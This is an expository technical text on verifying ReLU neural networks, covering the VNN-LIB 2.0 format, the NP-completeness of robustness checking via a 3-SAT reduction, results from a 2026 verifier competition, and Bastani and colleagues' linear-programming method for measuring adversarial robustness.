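Both inequalities are linear, although each contains both an input and an output. For x ≤ −1 the score is 1, and for larger x it is 2x + 3. In both ranges the score stays between x + 2 and x + 3, so the formula is unsatisfiable. Constant bounds would be less informative, since the tightest ones are 1 ≤ A ≤ 3.

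In one competition benchmark of this form, a network steers an aircraft along a taxiway. The designers approximated the network with a set of linear functions, each valid in one region. For each region, the query is whether the network's output can leave a band around the linear function.

### The VNN-LIB format

Verifiers read such properties from VNN-LIB files. The network itself is in a separate file in ONNX, a common format for trained networks, so the VNN-LIB file contains only the constraints on inputs and outputs. In version 2.0, the query for the example network with ε = 7/4 looks like this, after an initial line that gives the version:

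```
(declare-network example
  (declare-input X real [1])
  (declare-output Y real [2]))
(assert (>= X[0] -1.75))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.75))
(assert (>= Y[1] Y[0]))
```

Operators come before their arguments. The assertions must all hold together and, as usual, they describe a counterexample. Y[0] is the score of label A and Y[1] that of label B. Version 1.0 has only the assertions. In that version, variables whose names begin with X are inputs, and those whose names begin with Y are outputs.

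The competition uses a restricted form, in which a disjunction of conjunctions for the inputs is joined by "and" to another for the outputs. A robustness query for ten labels has one input box and nine output alternatives. Three input boxes would give 27 combinations, since each box is paired with each alternative.

Roy and colleagues list four defects of version 1.0. It has no formal grammar, so tools came to accept incompatible variants. It has no precise definition of what a query means, so no one can prove that a tool interprets queries correctly. Users can't state which kind of numbers the verifier should reason about. A query can cover only one network, with one input array and one output array.

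People worked around the last defect by changing the network. For monotonicity, they merged two copies into one ONNX file, so the verifier isn't told that the copies are identical and analyses a different file from the one in use. The network in the taxiing benchmark was given an extra connection that carries the inputs to the output layer, and a linear layer that combines them with the network's output. In the example above, this would mean computing D = A − x − 2.5 inside the network and testing D < −0.5 ∨ D > 0.5. A benchmark on power grids computes sines and cosines inside the network because the format has no trigonometric functions.

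In December 2025, *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced a formal grammar and semantics, and support for several networks, several inputs and outputs, and constraints on hidden layers. Users can declare that two networks are equal, or that they have the same structure but different weights, so a verifier can reuse results from one when checking the other. Users must also specify a number type. The type "real" in the example lets the verifier treat the network as a function over real numbers, although computers run it with rounded numbers.

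Ladner and colleagues write that version 1.0 lacked linear arithmetic, whereas Roy and colleagues write that version 2.0 keeps the same arithmetic operations. Version 1.0 had no official grammar, so what it allowed depended on each tool's parser, which may explain the disagreement.

The 2026 competition was the first to use version 2.0. All 24 benchmarks in the regular track came in both the old and new versions, so none of them needed the added expressiveness. Four of the six benchmarks in the extended track came only in version 2.0, including one on monotonicity and one on pairs of networks with the same structure, both based on ACAS Xu. These four contain 200 of the competition's 3,618 test cases.

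Support for version 2.0 varied among the tools. PyRAT's developers extended it to queries with several inputs and networks, which they say was possible because of how it tracks relations between variables. SobolBox still read version 1.0. Agate read version 2.0 but could not yet parse strict inequalities, so it could not handle a query like the one for monotonicity above. Most version 2.0 files caused no problems, and when a tool did not support a construct, its developers used the version 1.0 file if there was one. The organisers aim to use only version 2.0 in 2027.

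## Why disjunctions make the check intractable

Without disjunctions, a robustness check would be a single linear program. Each disjunction adds a choice between cases, so the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of disjunctions. The problem is NP-complete, which is reason to doubt that any algorithm can always avoid going through a huge number of combinations.

### Convex sets and unions

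A set is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. The solutions of one linear inequality form a half-space, which is convex. If two points satisfy every linear inequality in a conjunction, then every point between them does too, so the solution set of the conjunction is also convex.

The solution set of a disjunction is a union, and a union of convex sets need not be convex. For example, the points (z, h) = (−2, 0) and (2, 2) both satisfy the ReLU constraint h = max(0, z), the first in the inactive case and the second in the active case. Their midpoint (0, 1) does not, because a ReLU outputs 0 at z = 0.

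In the example network, the margin A − B is at most 3 when x ≤ 0 or x ≥ 1.4, but not in between. The inputs −1 and 2 both satisfy this bound, but their midpoint, 0.5, has a margin of 4.

Convexity makes searching much easier. Suppose we minimise a linear function over a convex set and reach a point where no small step within the set lowers the function. Then no better point exists in the set. If one did, the segment towards it would stay inside the set and the function would fall from the start of that segment, so a small step would have helped. In a non-convex set, the segment may leave the set, so a search can get stuck, as the slope-following attack on the example network did.

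When a conjunction of linear constraints has no solution, the proof of this is also short. We can always multiply the constraints by suitable numbers and add them up to get a contradiction such as 4 ≤ 3, so the proof needs only one number per constraint. With disjunctions, every combination of cases may need its own sum.

### Activation patterns

Choosing "active" or "inactive" for every ReLU reduces each disjunction to one of its cases, leaving a linear program. Such a choice is called an activation pattern. A network with n ReLUs has 2ⁿ activation patterns, and the robustness formula is satisfiable exactly when the linear program for at least one pattern has a solution.

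For the example network, the query asks for an input within ε of 0 with B ≥ A. Its four patterns give four small linear programs:

| First ReLU | Second ReLU | Allowed x | B ≥ A requires | ε = 7/4 | ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| inactive | inactive | x ≤ −1 | 0 ≥ 1 | no solution | no solution |
| active | inactive | −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 | x ≤ −3/2 | no solution | no solution |
| inactive | active | none | – | no solution | no solution |
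| active | active | x ≥ 1 | x ≥ 2 | no solution | 2 ≤ x ≤ 3 |

Only three of the four patterns can occur, but the formula does not list them, so a solver has to determine which three.

Four linear programs are easy to solve, but an ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs and therefore 2³⁰⁰ patterns, about 2·10⁹⁰. Solving a linear program for each pattern would take more than 10⁷³ years at a billion per second. Katz and colleagues note that a general SMT solver given the plain disjunctions can split the problem into all 2ⁿ cases. They report that this happens in practice, so they consider the approach usable only for very small networks.

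### A short certificate for every counterexample

Exhaustive search is slow, but a faster method might exist. The standard way to argue against this is to prove that the problem is NP-complete, which takes two steps. The first is to show that the problem is in NP, which requires a certificate for every query that has a counterexample.

*Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) uses the activation pattern as the certificate. We get this pattern by running the network on a counterexample and recording whether each ReLU is active, which takes one bit per ReLU. To check the certificate, we keep only the case of each disjunction that the pattern selects and solve the resulting linear program. Any solution also satisfies the original formula, so it contains a counterexample.

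Katz and colleagues used the counterexample itself as the certificate. A certificate must have polynomial length, but the counterexample's coordinates are real numbers, and Sälzer and Lange point out that Katz and colleagues gave no limit on the number of digits. A limit does exist, because if a linear program with rational coefficients has a solution, it has one whose coordinates are fractions of polynomial length. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), an expanded version of Sälzer and Lange's paper, proves this bound directly and extends membership in NP to all piecewise-linear activation functions.

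### Turning a Boolean formula into a robustness check

The second step is to show that a fast robustness checker would also solve a problem known to be NP-complete, usually 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula is a conjunction of clauses. Each clause is a disjunction of three literals, and each literal is a true-or-false variable or its negation. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of truth values makes every clause true. We can assume that each clause uses three different variables, since 3-SAT remains NP-complete with this restriction.

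Take a formula with v variables and c clauses. The network gets one input per variable, with values between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. A literal then has the value xᵢ, or 1 − xᵢ if it is negated. The network computes two quantities:

y₁ = 1 − Σ ReLU(1 − sum of the clause's three literals), with one term per clause,
y₂ = Σ (ReLU(xᵢ) − ReLU(2xᵢ − 1)), with one term per variable.

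When every input is 0 or 1, a true clause has at least one literal with value 1, so its ReLU outputs 0. The ReLU of a false clause outputs 1. Therefore, y₁ is 1 minus the number of false clauses.

The quantity y₂ penalises inputs that are neither 0 nor 1. Its term for xᵢ is xᵢ − 0 = xᵢ when xᵢ is between 0 and 1/2, and xᵢ − (2xᵢ − 1) = 1 − xᵢ when xᵢ is between 1/2 and 1. The term therefore equals the distance from xᵢ to the nearer of 0 and 1, and is zero only when xᵢ is 0 or 1.

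The network has two labels, with scores

A = 1/2 and B = y₁ − y₂.

The reference input x₀ is the centre of the cube, where every coordinate is 1/2. Since ε = 1/2, the allowed inputs fill the cube exactly. At the centre, each clause's literals add up to 3/2, so all the clause ReLUs are inactive and y₁ = 1, while y₂ = v/2. A clause involves three different variables, so v is at least 3 and B is at most −1/2. The network labels the centre A, and we can ask whether label B wins anywhere in the cube.

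As a small example, take the formula

(p ∨ q ∨ r) ∧ (¬p ∨ q ∨ ¬r),

with inputs x₁, x₂ and x₃ for p, q and r. The two clause units are

u₁ = ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃) and u₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1).

| Input (x₁, x₂, x₃) | u₁ | u₂ | y₁ | y₂ | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
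| (0.2, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.1, 0.2) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The first row is the assignment "p true, q and r false". It satisfies the formula, so B reaches 1 and exceeds A. The last row is also a counterexample, although none of its coordinates is 0 or 1.

### Why the translation is correct

Suppose first that the formula is satisfiable. At the 0/1 point for a satisfying assignment, every clause ReLU outputs 0 and every term of y₂ is 0. So B = 1, which is more than 1/2, and the network is not robust.

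Suppose the formula is unsatisfiable. We must show that B stays below 1/2 at every point of the cube, including points that don't represent assignments. Let x be any allowed input, and round each coordinate to the nearer of 0 and 1, choosing either at 1/2. The rounded point is an assignment, so it makes at least one clause false, which means all three literals in that clause are 0. At x, each of these literals equals the distance its coordinate moved in rounding. Call these distances d₁, d₂ and d₃.

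The ReLU for this clause therefore outputs at least 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + d₃). The other clause ReLUs output at least 0, which gives

y₁ ≤ d₁ + d₂ + d₃.

But y₂ sums the same kind of distance over all variables, so it is at least d₁ + d₂ + d₃. Therefore B = y₁ − y₂ ≤ 0 everywhere in the cube, and the network is robust.

In the table, (0.2, 0.1, 0.1) rounds to (0, 0, 0), which makes the first clause false. The distances add up to 0.4, both y₁ and y₂ equal 0.4, and B is exactly 0.

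The argument needs three different variables per clause, because otherwise a distance could contribute several times to y₁ but only once to y₂. For example, (p ∨ p ∨ p) ∧ (¬p ∨ ¬p ∨ ¬p) is unsatisfiable. At x₁ = 0.4, the literals add up to 1.2 in the first clause and 1.8 in the second, so y₁ = 1 and y₂ = 0.4. The score B would be 0.6, giving a false counterexample.

The proof also shows that rounding any counterexample gives a satisfying assignment. If B is above 0 at some input, the rounded input makes every clause true. For example, the counterexample (0.9, 0.1, 0.2) rounds to (1, 0, 0), which satisfies the formula.

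The network has c + 2v ReLUs in a single hidden layer, and constructing it takes polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm for finding counterexamples would therefore solve 3-SAT in polynomial time. Together with the certificate, this reduction makes the question "Is there a counterexample?" NP-complete, so "Is the network robust?" is coNP-complete. If NP and coNP are different, as most researchers believe, no proof format gives every robust network a polynomial-length proof checkable in polynomial time.

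### Which disjunctions matter

Most of the ReLUs in this network are harmless. In the query B ≥ A, the output u of a clause unit only ever lowers B. We can therefore replace its disjunction with the conjunction

u ≥ 0 ∧ u ≥ 1 − (sum of the literals).

This allows u to be larger than the ReLU's true output, but a solution with a larger u remains a solution when we lower u to the true value. So the answer to the query doesn't change. The units ReLU(xᵢ) also need no disjunction, because xᵢ is never negative.

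The remaining v units, ReLU(2xᵢ − 1), raise B. Each has two cases, xᵢ ≤ 1/2 and xᵢ ≥ 1/2, which correspond to setting the variable to false or true, so the 2ᵛ remaining patterns match the 2ᵛ truth assignments one-to-one.

Sälzer and Lange obtain a related result by replacing the clause ReLUs with plain sums and requiring each sum to be at least 1, which takes one linear inequality per clause. The only remaining ReLUs force the inputs to be 0 or 1, and each depends on a single input. Finding a solution is still NP-hard.

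The same reasoning shows that a query is a single linear program, and therefore easy, when increasing any ReLU's output can only make a violation harder to achieve, as with the clause units here. In the example network, checking whether score A can drop to 1/2 is such a query. It needs only the constraints h₁ ≥ 0, h₁ ≥ x + 1 and 1 + 2·h₁ ≤ 1/2, with no disjunction. The last constraint requires h₁ ≤ −1/4, which contradicts the first, so A cannot drop to 1/2. Checking whether A can rise above some value does need the disjunction.

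### The original proof and its repair

Katz and colleagues published the NP-completeness result in 2017, using a translation from 3-SAT with the same clause units. They require the clause outputs to sum to the number of clauses. This works if every input is 0 or 1. But the allowed inputs form a box, and a conjunction of linear constraints cannot restrict a number to just the values 0 and 1, because {0, 1} is not convex.

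To get around this, they added a small unit for each input, which computes

max(0, δ − x) + max(0, x − 1 + δ)

for a very small number δ. They required its output to lie between 0 and δ, and claimed that this holds only if x is within δ of 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange found that the claim is false. In the middle of the range both terms are 0, and 0 is an allowed output, so the requirement excludes nothing.

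This invalidates the proof. If every input is 1/2, the literals in each clause add up to 3/2, so every clause unit outputs its maximum of 1 and the network meets all the requirements, even when the formula is unsatisfiable.

Sälzer and Lange replaced the faulty unit with

max(0, 1/2 − x) + max(0, x − 1/2) − 1/2,

which equals |x − 1/2| − 1/2 and is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. Requiring an output of exactly 0 then does what Katz and colleagues intended. According to Sälzer and Lange, Katz and colleagues repaired this part differently in an extended version of their paper in 2021, but did not fix the missing limit on the length of the certificate. Neither flaw affects the result itself, which Sälzer and Lange never doubted.

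They also showed that the check is already hard for much simpler networks, with one hidden layer and one output, when the inputs lie in a box and the output must satisfy a single equation. The output equals B + v/2 − 1, where B is the score above, so it takes the required value v/2 exactly when B = 1. Using B as the score in a robustness check keeps the two cases far apart, since B either reaches 1 or never exceeds 0.

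The problem also stays NP-hard if every weight and constant is zero, a fixed positive number or a fixed negative number. The 2021 proofs used some units without an activation function, but the expanded version shows that the problem is NP-hard even for networks that use only ReLU activations.

### Approximate answers are hard too

In general, a rough estimate of the largest value of B is no easier to get than an exact answer. Over the whole cube, this maximum is either exactly 1 or at most 0, so an algorithm that estimated it with an error below 1/2 could tell the two cases apart and decide 3-SAT. Multiplying both scores by 1,000 raises that error limit to 500 without making the problem easier, and a large enough factor does the same for any fixed error.

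The distance ρ is equally hard to approximate. We put a layer in front of the network that clips each input to the range from 0 to 1 by computing ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), so inputs outside the cube get the same labels as points on its surface. If the formula is satisfiable, some input within 1/2 of the centre gets label B, so ρ is at most 1/2. If it is unsatisfiable, no input at any distance gets label B. We can make ρ finite again by adding ReLU(x₁ − 1,000) to the output for B, which makes ρ at least 1,000.

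Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate of ρ within any fixed factor, even 1,000. A polynomial-time verifier can still return a correct lower bound on ρ, but on some networks that bound will be too low by an arbitrarily large factor.

### Networks with few ReLUs or few inputs

Checking a network with k ReLUs requires solving at most 2ᵏ linear programs. If k stays fixed while the rest of the network grows, solving them all takes polynomial time, as Sälzer and Lange observe. A network with ten ReLUs, for example, requires at most 1,024 linear programs, however many inputs it has.

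A small number of inputs also limits the patterns. Each ReLU in the first layer switches along a flat boundary in the input space, and n such boundaries divide a space of d dimensions into at most

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

regions, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n. With one input this is n + 1, which is why the example network has three patterns. A layer of 50 ReLUs on five inputs has at most 2,369,936 patterns, compared with 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, without the limit on inputs.

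Within one region, the next layer's boundaries are again flat, so the same bound applies to each further layer. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs and six layers of 50 ReLUs, which gives at most about 2·10³⁸ patterns, far fewer than 2·10⁹⁰ but still too many to enumerate.

For a fixed number of layers and d inputs, the bound is polynomial in n, but the exponent grows with d. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that this is hard to avoid, assuming the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used conjecture which implies that 3-SAT takes exponential time. It considers a simple satisfiability query, whether a network with at least three layers ever outputs anything other than zero. Under this assumption, no algorithm can answer the query in time ρ(d)·N^o(d), where N is the length of the network's description, ρ is any function (not a distance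 here), and o(d) is an exponent that grows more slowly than d, such as √d.

Some other questions about networks can be more tractable. The same paper reports that Froese and colleagues can decide whether a two-layer network is injective, meaning that it never maps two different inputs to the same output, in time (d + 1)^d multiplied by a polynomial in N whose degree does not depend on d. This line of research, which includes *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) by Froese, Grillo and Skutella, thus shows that some questions become manageable when there are few inputs and others do not.

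If the number of layers can grow, even a single input is enough to make the problem hard. Take the small network

t(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1/2).

Two ReLUs can compute a function that rises from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0 as its input goes from 0 to 1. Applying the function twice gives two peaks, and each further application doubles the number of peaks. After ten applications, the network has 20 ReLUs, but its graph has 1,024 straight pieces over that input range.

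Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, use this kind of repeated folding to prove that verification is NP-complete for networks with one input between 0 and 1 and only four ReLUs per layer. They encode a truth assignment as the base-4 digits of one number, with 1 for true and 3 for false. For example, "true, false, true" becomes 0.131 in base 4, which is 29/64. The network extracts the digits one at a time and checks the clauses along the way.

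The digits 1 and 3 leave a gap between 1/2 and 3/4 in which the network's output can climb gradually. Ordinary binary digits would not work, because the first digit jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 1/2 and a ReLU network can only compute continuous functions. Inputs in a gap stand for no assignment, but the solver could still pick them. Bournez and colleagues exclude them with a component two ReLUs wide. Applied once per variable, this component outputs 0 only for inputs very close to the 2ⁿ numbers that encode assignments of n variables.

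Networks with one ReLU per layer are easy to check, because their output can only rise or only fall and has polynomially many straight pieces. For widths of two and three, the complexity on the full range from 0 to 1 is still open. Bournez and colleagues also show that even approximating the smallest output is NP-hard at width four.

### What this means for trained networks

NP-completeness concerns the hardest networks in a class as their size grows. The networks in these proofs have weights derived from a Boolean formula rather than learned from data. Sälzer and Lange argue that practical networks easily meet the conditions for hardness, so a useful class with a polynomial-time check is unlikely to exist. Their argument is convincing for classes defined by architecture or by the permitted weights, but a particular trained network can be easier to check than the hardest networks in its class.

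A small ε does not by itself make the check tractable. We can shrink the cube in the proof to any size by enlarging the first layer's weights to match. For ε = 1/255, the weights become 127.5 times as large. The resulting network's output changes very steeply within a tiny region. In a less steep network, small changes to the input leave many ReLUs in the same state throughout the box, so a verifier can drop their disjunctions.

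The theory also doesn't specify the size at which checking becomes difficult. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck each answered all 186 ACAS Xu queries within the limit of 116 seconds per query, although each network has 300 ReLUs. Ladner and colleagues recall that the original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and that some queries never finished. Katz and colleagues had already found that their search could ignore many of the ReLUs. These results don't guarantee that another network will be easy to check, because no theorem identifies in advance which trained networks are easy and which are hard.

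### The SAT ReLU benchmark

The translation from 3-SAT is useful for testing verifiers because the correct answer can be determined from the Boolean formula. For most difficult queries, nobody knows the answer independently of the verifiers. Edoardo Manino used the translation to build the competition's SAT ReLU benchmark from 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable random 3-SAT formulas, with 2 to 100 variables and between one and five clauses per variable.

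Each network has one hidden layer of c + 2v ReLUs and two outputs. The first output, y₁, reaches 1 if all clauses are true, and the second, y₂, is positive if any input is neither 0 nor 1. The query is whether some input gives y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0. The robustness check above combines the two outputs into one score, but the benchmark keeps them separate, which lets clauses repeat a variable, as they must in formulas with only two variables.

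The time limits add up to 2.8 hours, or about 100 seconds per query. The results of the 13 tools were as follows:

| Tool | Unsatisfiable, proven (of 50) | Satisfiable, solution found (of 50) | Penalised answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Bright | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Vibecheck | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| CORA | 50 | 49 | 1 |
| PyRAT | 39 | 50 | 0 |
| ACT | 1 | 50 | 0 |
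| NNV | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| n2v | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 0 | 49 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 31 | 34 | 14 |
| nnenum | 3 | 28 | 0 |
| Agate | 1 | 0 | 42 |

Four tools solved every instance in the benchmark. This is consistent with NP-completeness because the formulas are small. Modern SAT solvers usually decide random 3-SAT formulas with 100 variables in well under a second. The benchmark is therefore more useful for finding errors in verifiers than for measuring how far they scale.

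Some tools were much better at finding solutions than at proving that none exist. ACT, NNV, n2v and SobolBox found 199 of a possible 200 solutions between them but completed only one proof. A tool can find a solution by a lucky guess, but a proof has to exclude all 2ᵛ assignments. SobolBox has a search mode for inputs that are 0 or 1 that never reports a proof.

The competition's organisers penalise wrong answers, including reported violations without a valid counterexample. Agate's developer attributes its poor performance partly to a last-minute bug that produced invalid counterexamples. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool that runs an attack and then tries to prove the property with linear bounds, received 14 penalties. CORA proved all 50 unsatisfiable cases, so its one penalty must come from a satisfiable formula.

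## Fixing one case of every disjunction to get a linear program

Fixing one activation pattern turns the robustness formula into a single linear program. Bastani and colleagues fix the pattern of the reference input x₀, so their program covers only inputs that share that pattern. It can find adversarial examples among those inputs, but it misses any that have a different pattern.

### The convex restriction

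If a formula contains P ∨ Q and we replace this part with P, every solution of the new formula also solves the old one. We may lose solutions but never gain any. Once no disjunctions are left, the remaining solutions form a convex set, and Bastani and colleagues call the new formula a convex restriction of the old one. (A convex relaxation is the opposite, since it adds points instead of removing them.)

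To choose the cases, they run the network on x₀ and look at the value z that each ReLU receives:

- If z ≤ 0 at x₀, they keep z ≤ 0 ∧ h = 0.
- If z > 0 at x₀, they keep z ≥ 0 ∧ h = z.

The paper by Bastani and colleagues swaps the two equalities, giving h = z in the inactive case and h = 0 in the active one. One of its six NIPS 2016 reviewers seems to have noticed the error, but it stayed in the text. Read literally, the swapped constraints together with the original disjunctions would force z = 0 at every ReLU, which would usually exclude even x₀. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019), a survey that reimplements the method under the name ILP (iterative linear programming), has the equalities right.

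Max pooling works similarly. Whichever value in the patch is largest at x₀ has to stay the largest.

The inputs that satisfy all the chosen cases form the linear region of x₀. Within it, every score is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Croce and Hein (2018) write the scores as V·x + a in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*. V is the product of the layers' weight matrices, with the rows of inactive ReLUs set to zero. Computing it takes little more work than running the network once. Describing the region takes one inequality per ReLU.

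The linear program minimises ε under these constraints:

- x lies within ε of x₀.
- x lies in the linear region of x₀.
- The rival label scores at least as high as every other label.

Its smallest ε is the estimate of the pointwise robustness ρ, written ρ̂. If the program has no solution, ρ̂ is infinite.

In the example network at x₀ = 0, the linear region is −1 ≤ x ≤ 1. The margin there is 2x + 3, so label B requires x ≤ −3/2, which is outside the region. The linear program therefore has no solution and ρ̂ is infinite, although ρ = 2. All counterexamples lie beyond x = 2, where the second ReLU is active.

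If we start from x₀ = 1.5 instead, both ReLUs are active and the region is x ≥ 1. The margin in this region is 10 − 5x, which reaches zero at x = 2, where label B ties. The linear program returns 0.5, which is exactly ρ at this input.

### Adding constraints only when needed

A large network produces a large linear program, but most of the inequalities don't affect the solution. Bastani and colleagues give an example of a network with eight hidden units, where two of the eight inequalities imply the other six.

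They therefore start with the equalities alone and solve that smaller program. They check which of the omitted inequalities the solution violates, add those, and solve again, repeating until the solution violates none. On a poster about the paper, Bastani and colleagues describe this as an abstraction-refinement loop, a standard technique in program verification that starts with a coarse description and adds detail where needed.

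The loop gives the same final answer as solving the full program. Leaving out constraints cannot raise the minimum, so if an optimal solution of the smaller program satisfies all the omitted constraints, it is also optimal for the full program. If the smaller program has no solution, neither does the full one. The loop always ends because there are finitely many constraints to add.

The version in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* starts with the label constraint and initially omits only the inequalities that bound the region. For the example network at x₀ = 0, its first program minimises |x| subject to 2x + 3 ≤ 0 and returns x = −1.5, which violates x ≥ −1. Adding that inequality leaves the program with no solution, so the loop ends without using x ≤ 1. From x₀ = 1.5, the first program returns x = 2, which satisfies both region constraints.

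On a digit classifier, one input took about 1.5 seconds with this loop and more than two minutes without it. These figures imply a speedup of at least 80 times, though Bastani and colleagues describe it as an order of magnitude.

### Which way the estimate errs

Every solution of the restricted program corresponds to a real run of the network, so the estimate ρ̂ is never below ρ. It can be above ρ because the nearest adversarial example may lie in another linear region, or may have a label other than the second-ranked one, which is the only label the search covers.

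The estimate can be finite and still too high. Take a network with one ReLU and the scores

A = 4 − x − 6·ReLU(−x − 1) and B = 0.

At x₀ = 0 the ReLU is inactive and the label is A. The region is x ≥ −1, where A = 4 − x, so the program returns x = 4 and ρ̂ = 4. But A also reaches 0 at x = −2, outside this region, so ρ is only 2.

Suppose we ask whether this network is robust for ε = 3. The program's nearest solution, x = 4, is outside the box, but this does not prove that the network is robust, since x = −2.5 is inside the box and gets label B. The method should therefore return "unknown". The survey's code returns "unknown" when the program has no solution, but "holds" when the solution lies outside the box. In this example it would wrongly report that the network is robust, although the survey lists the method as sound.

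The restricted program can prove robustness only if the whole box lies inside the linear region. In the example network, the box around x₀ = 0 with ε = 0.9 does, so the absence of a solution proves robustness there. With more than two labels, we would also have to check every rival label. However, no ReLU changes its case within such a box, so the disjunctions did not make the problem harder to begin with.

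### Adversarial frequency and severity

A single value of ρ describes one input. To describe a whole network, Bastani and colleagues define two statistics over inputs drawn at random from the same source as the test data:

- The adversarial frequency is the probability that ρ ≤ ε.
- The adversarial severity is the average of ρ over the inputs with ρ ≤ ε.

A smaller severity value is worse, because the adversarial examples are closer to the original inputs. Both frequency and severity are estimated by averaging over the test set, with ρ̂ in place of ρ. The estimated frequency is never above the true frequency on the test set. The estimated severity can be too high or too low, because replacing ρ with ρ̂ raises some of the values being averaged and pushes others past ε, which removes them from the average.

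Severity can also make a network look worse after it has become more robust, a defect that one of the reviewers raised in a slightly different form. Suppose ε = 20 and two inputs have ρ = 4 and ρ = 18, so the severity is 11. If retraining raises the 18 to 25 and leaves the 4 alone, the severity drops to 4, because inputs with ρ > ε are excluded. The reviewer suggested counting those inputs as zero, but that average also drops, from 11 to 2. Averaging the smaller of ρ and ε over all inputs would avoid the problem, giving 11 before retraining and 12 after.

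Bastani, Ioannou and colleagues, in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness*, a shorter account of the same work, define only the frequency.

### The experiments on digits

In 2016, Bastani and colleagues tested their method on LeNet, a small convolutional network for MNIST digits, after replacing its sigmoids with ReLUs. They set ε to 20 grey levels. They compared their method with the L-BFGS attack of Szegedy and colleagues, which minimises a weighted sum of the network's error on the target label and the size of the change to the input. The two methods took about the same time per input.

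The linear program found an adversarial example within 20 grey levels for 7.15% of the test digits, and L-BFGS found one for 1.32%. The signed gradient method, which changes every pixel by the full 20 levels in whichever direction increases the error, found one adversarial example among the 10,000 test digits and four among the 60,000 training digits.

One reviewer asked why finding more adversarial examples makes the estimate less biased. It does because both methods can only underestimate the frequency. At least 7.15% of the digits have an adversarial example that close, so the estimate of 1.32% is too low by a factor of more than five. However, L-BFGS was a weak baseline, and another reviewer complained that there was no evidence it had been reproduced correctly.

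### Retraining and overfitting

They then retrained LeNet for one or two rounds on the original digits plus adversarial examples, at a lower learning rate. They used examples from L-BFGS for one pair of networks and examples from the linear program for the other.

The optimum of the linear program is usually a tie between the two labels, and rounding the pixels to whole grey levels can turn the image back into one that the network labels correctly. Examples used for retraining therefore had to give the rival label a lead of at least 3.0. For L-BFGS the required lead was only 0.15, because it found far fewer examples with a larger one. Even with the 0.15 lead, rounding made the network label 8.3% of the L-BFGS examples from the training set correctly again.

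| Network | Accuracy (%) | Frequency by L-BFGS (%) | Frequency by LP (%) | Severity by L-BFGS | Severity by LP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original LeNet | 99.08 | 1.32 | 7.15 | 11.9 | 12.4 |
| L-BFGS examples, 1 round | 99.14 | 1.02 | 6.89 | 11.0 | 12.3 |
| L-BFGS examples, 2 rounds | 99.15 | 0.99 | 6.97 | 10.9 | 12.4 |
| LP examples, 1 round | 99.17 | 1.18 | 5.40 | 12.8 | 12.2 |
| LP examples, 2 rounds | 99.23 | 1.12 | 5.03 | 12.2 | 11.7 |

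These figures are the basis for their claim that networks overfit to the attack used in training. After two rounds of training with L-BFGS examples, the frequency fell by a quarter when measured with L-BFGS, but only from 7.15% to 6.97% when measured with the linear program. Two rounds with examples from the linear program lowered the frequency by 30% when measured with the linear program and by 15% when measured with L-BFGS.

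The evidence for overfitting to L-BFGS is good, but it does not establish which retrained network is more robust. A reviewer objected that Bastani and colleagues also measure robustness with their own algorithm. The table supports this concern, since each method ranks the network trained on its own examples first. All the frequencies are lower bounds, so the true values, at least 5.03% for one network and at least 6.97% for the other, could fall in either order. An exact method would be needed to determine which is higher.

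The table also shows the defect of severity. As measured by the linear program, two rounds of training on the linear program's own examples reduced severity from 12.4 to 11.7, which makes the network look less robust. But the average of min(ρ̂, 20), which we can calculate from the table, rose slightly from 19.46 to 19.58.

### The experiment on photographs

Bastani and colleagues also applied the method to a 23-layer "network-in-network" classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The method took 10 to 15 seconds per image on an eight-core processor. The network labelled 91.31% of the test images correctly, but its adversarial frequency was 61.5% and the average distance to the adversarial examples was only 2.82 levels. In one case, a change of 3 levels switched the network's label from "automobile" to "truck".

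One round of retraining on examples from the linear program lowered the frequency to 59.6% and raised the average distance to 3.88. Accuracy on ordinary images fell to 90.35%, which means about 11% more errors. Bastani and colleagues concluded that a significant improvement would need new techniques. One reviewer criticised the lack of a comparison with L-BFGS on this network, and doubted that 15 seconds per example would be fast enough for retraining on ImageNet, a much larger image collection.

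### Is the region too small?

The reviewers objected mainly to the restriction itself. Bastani and colleagues had justified it with the hypothesis that adversarial examples exist because networks behave linearly. But one reviewer pointed out that a network may be approximately linear over a much larger area than the one where it is exactly linear. Another noted that researchers had already found adversarial examples outside the linear region, some of which might be closer to x₀. The example network confirms that this can happen, and changing the solver would not prevent it.

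Katz and colleagues raised a related objection. They say the method relies on a neighbourhood small enough that every ReLU stays in one state, and that it is unclear what to do when a ReLU is exactly on the boundary between active and inactive at x₀.

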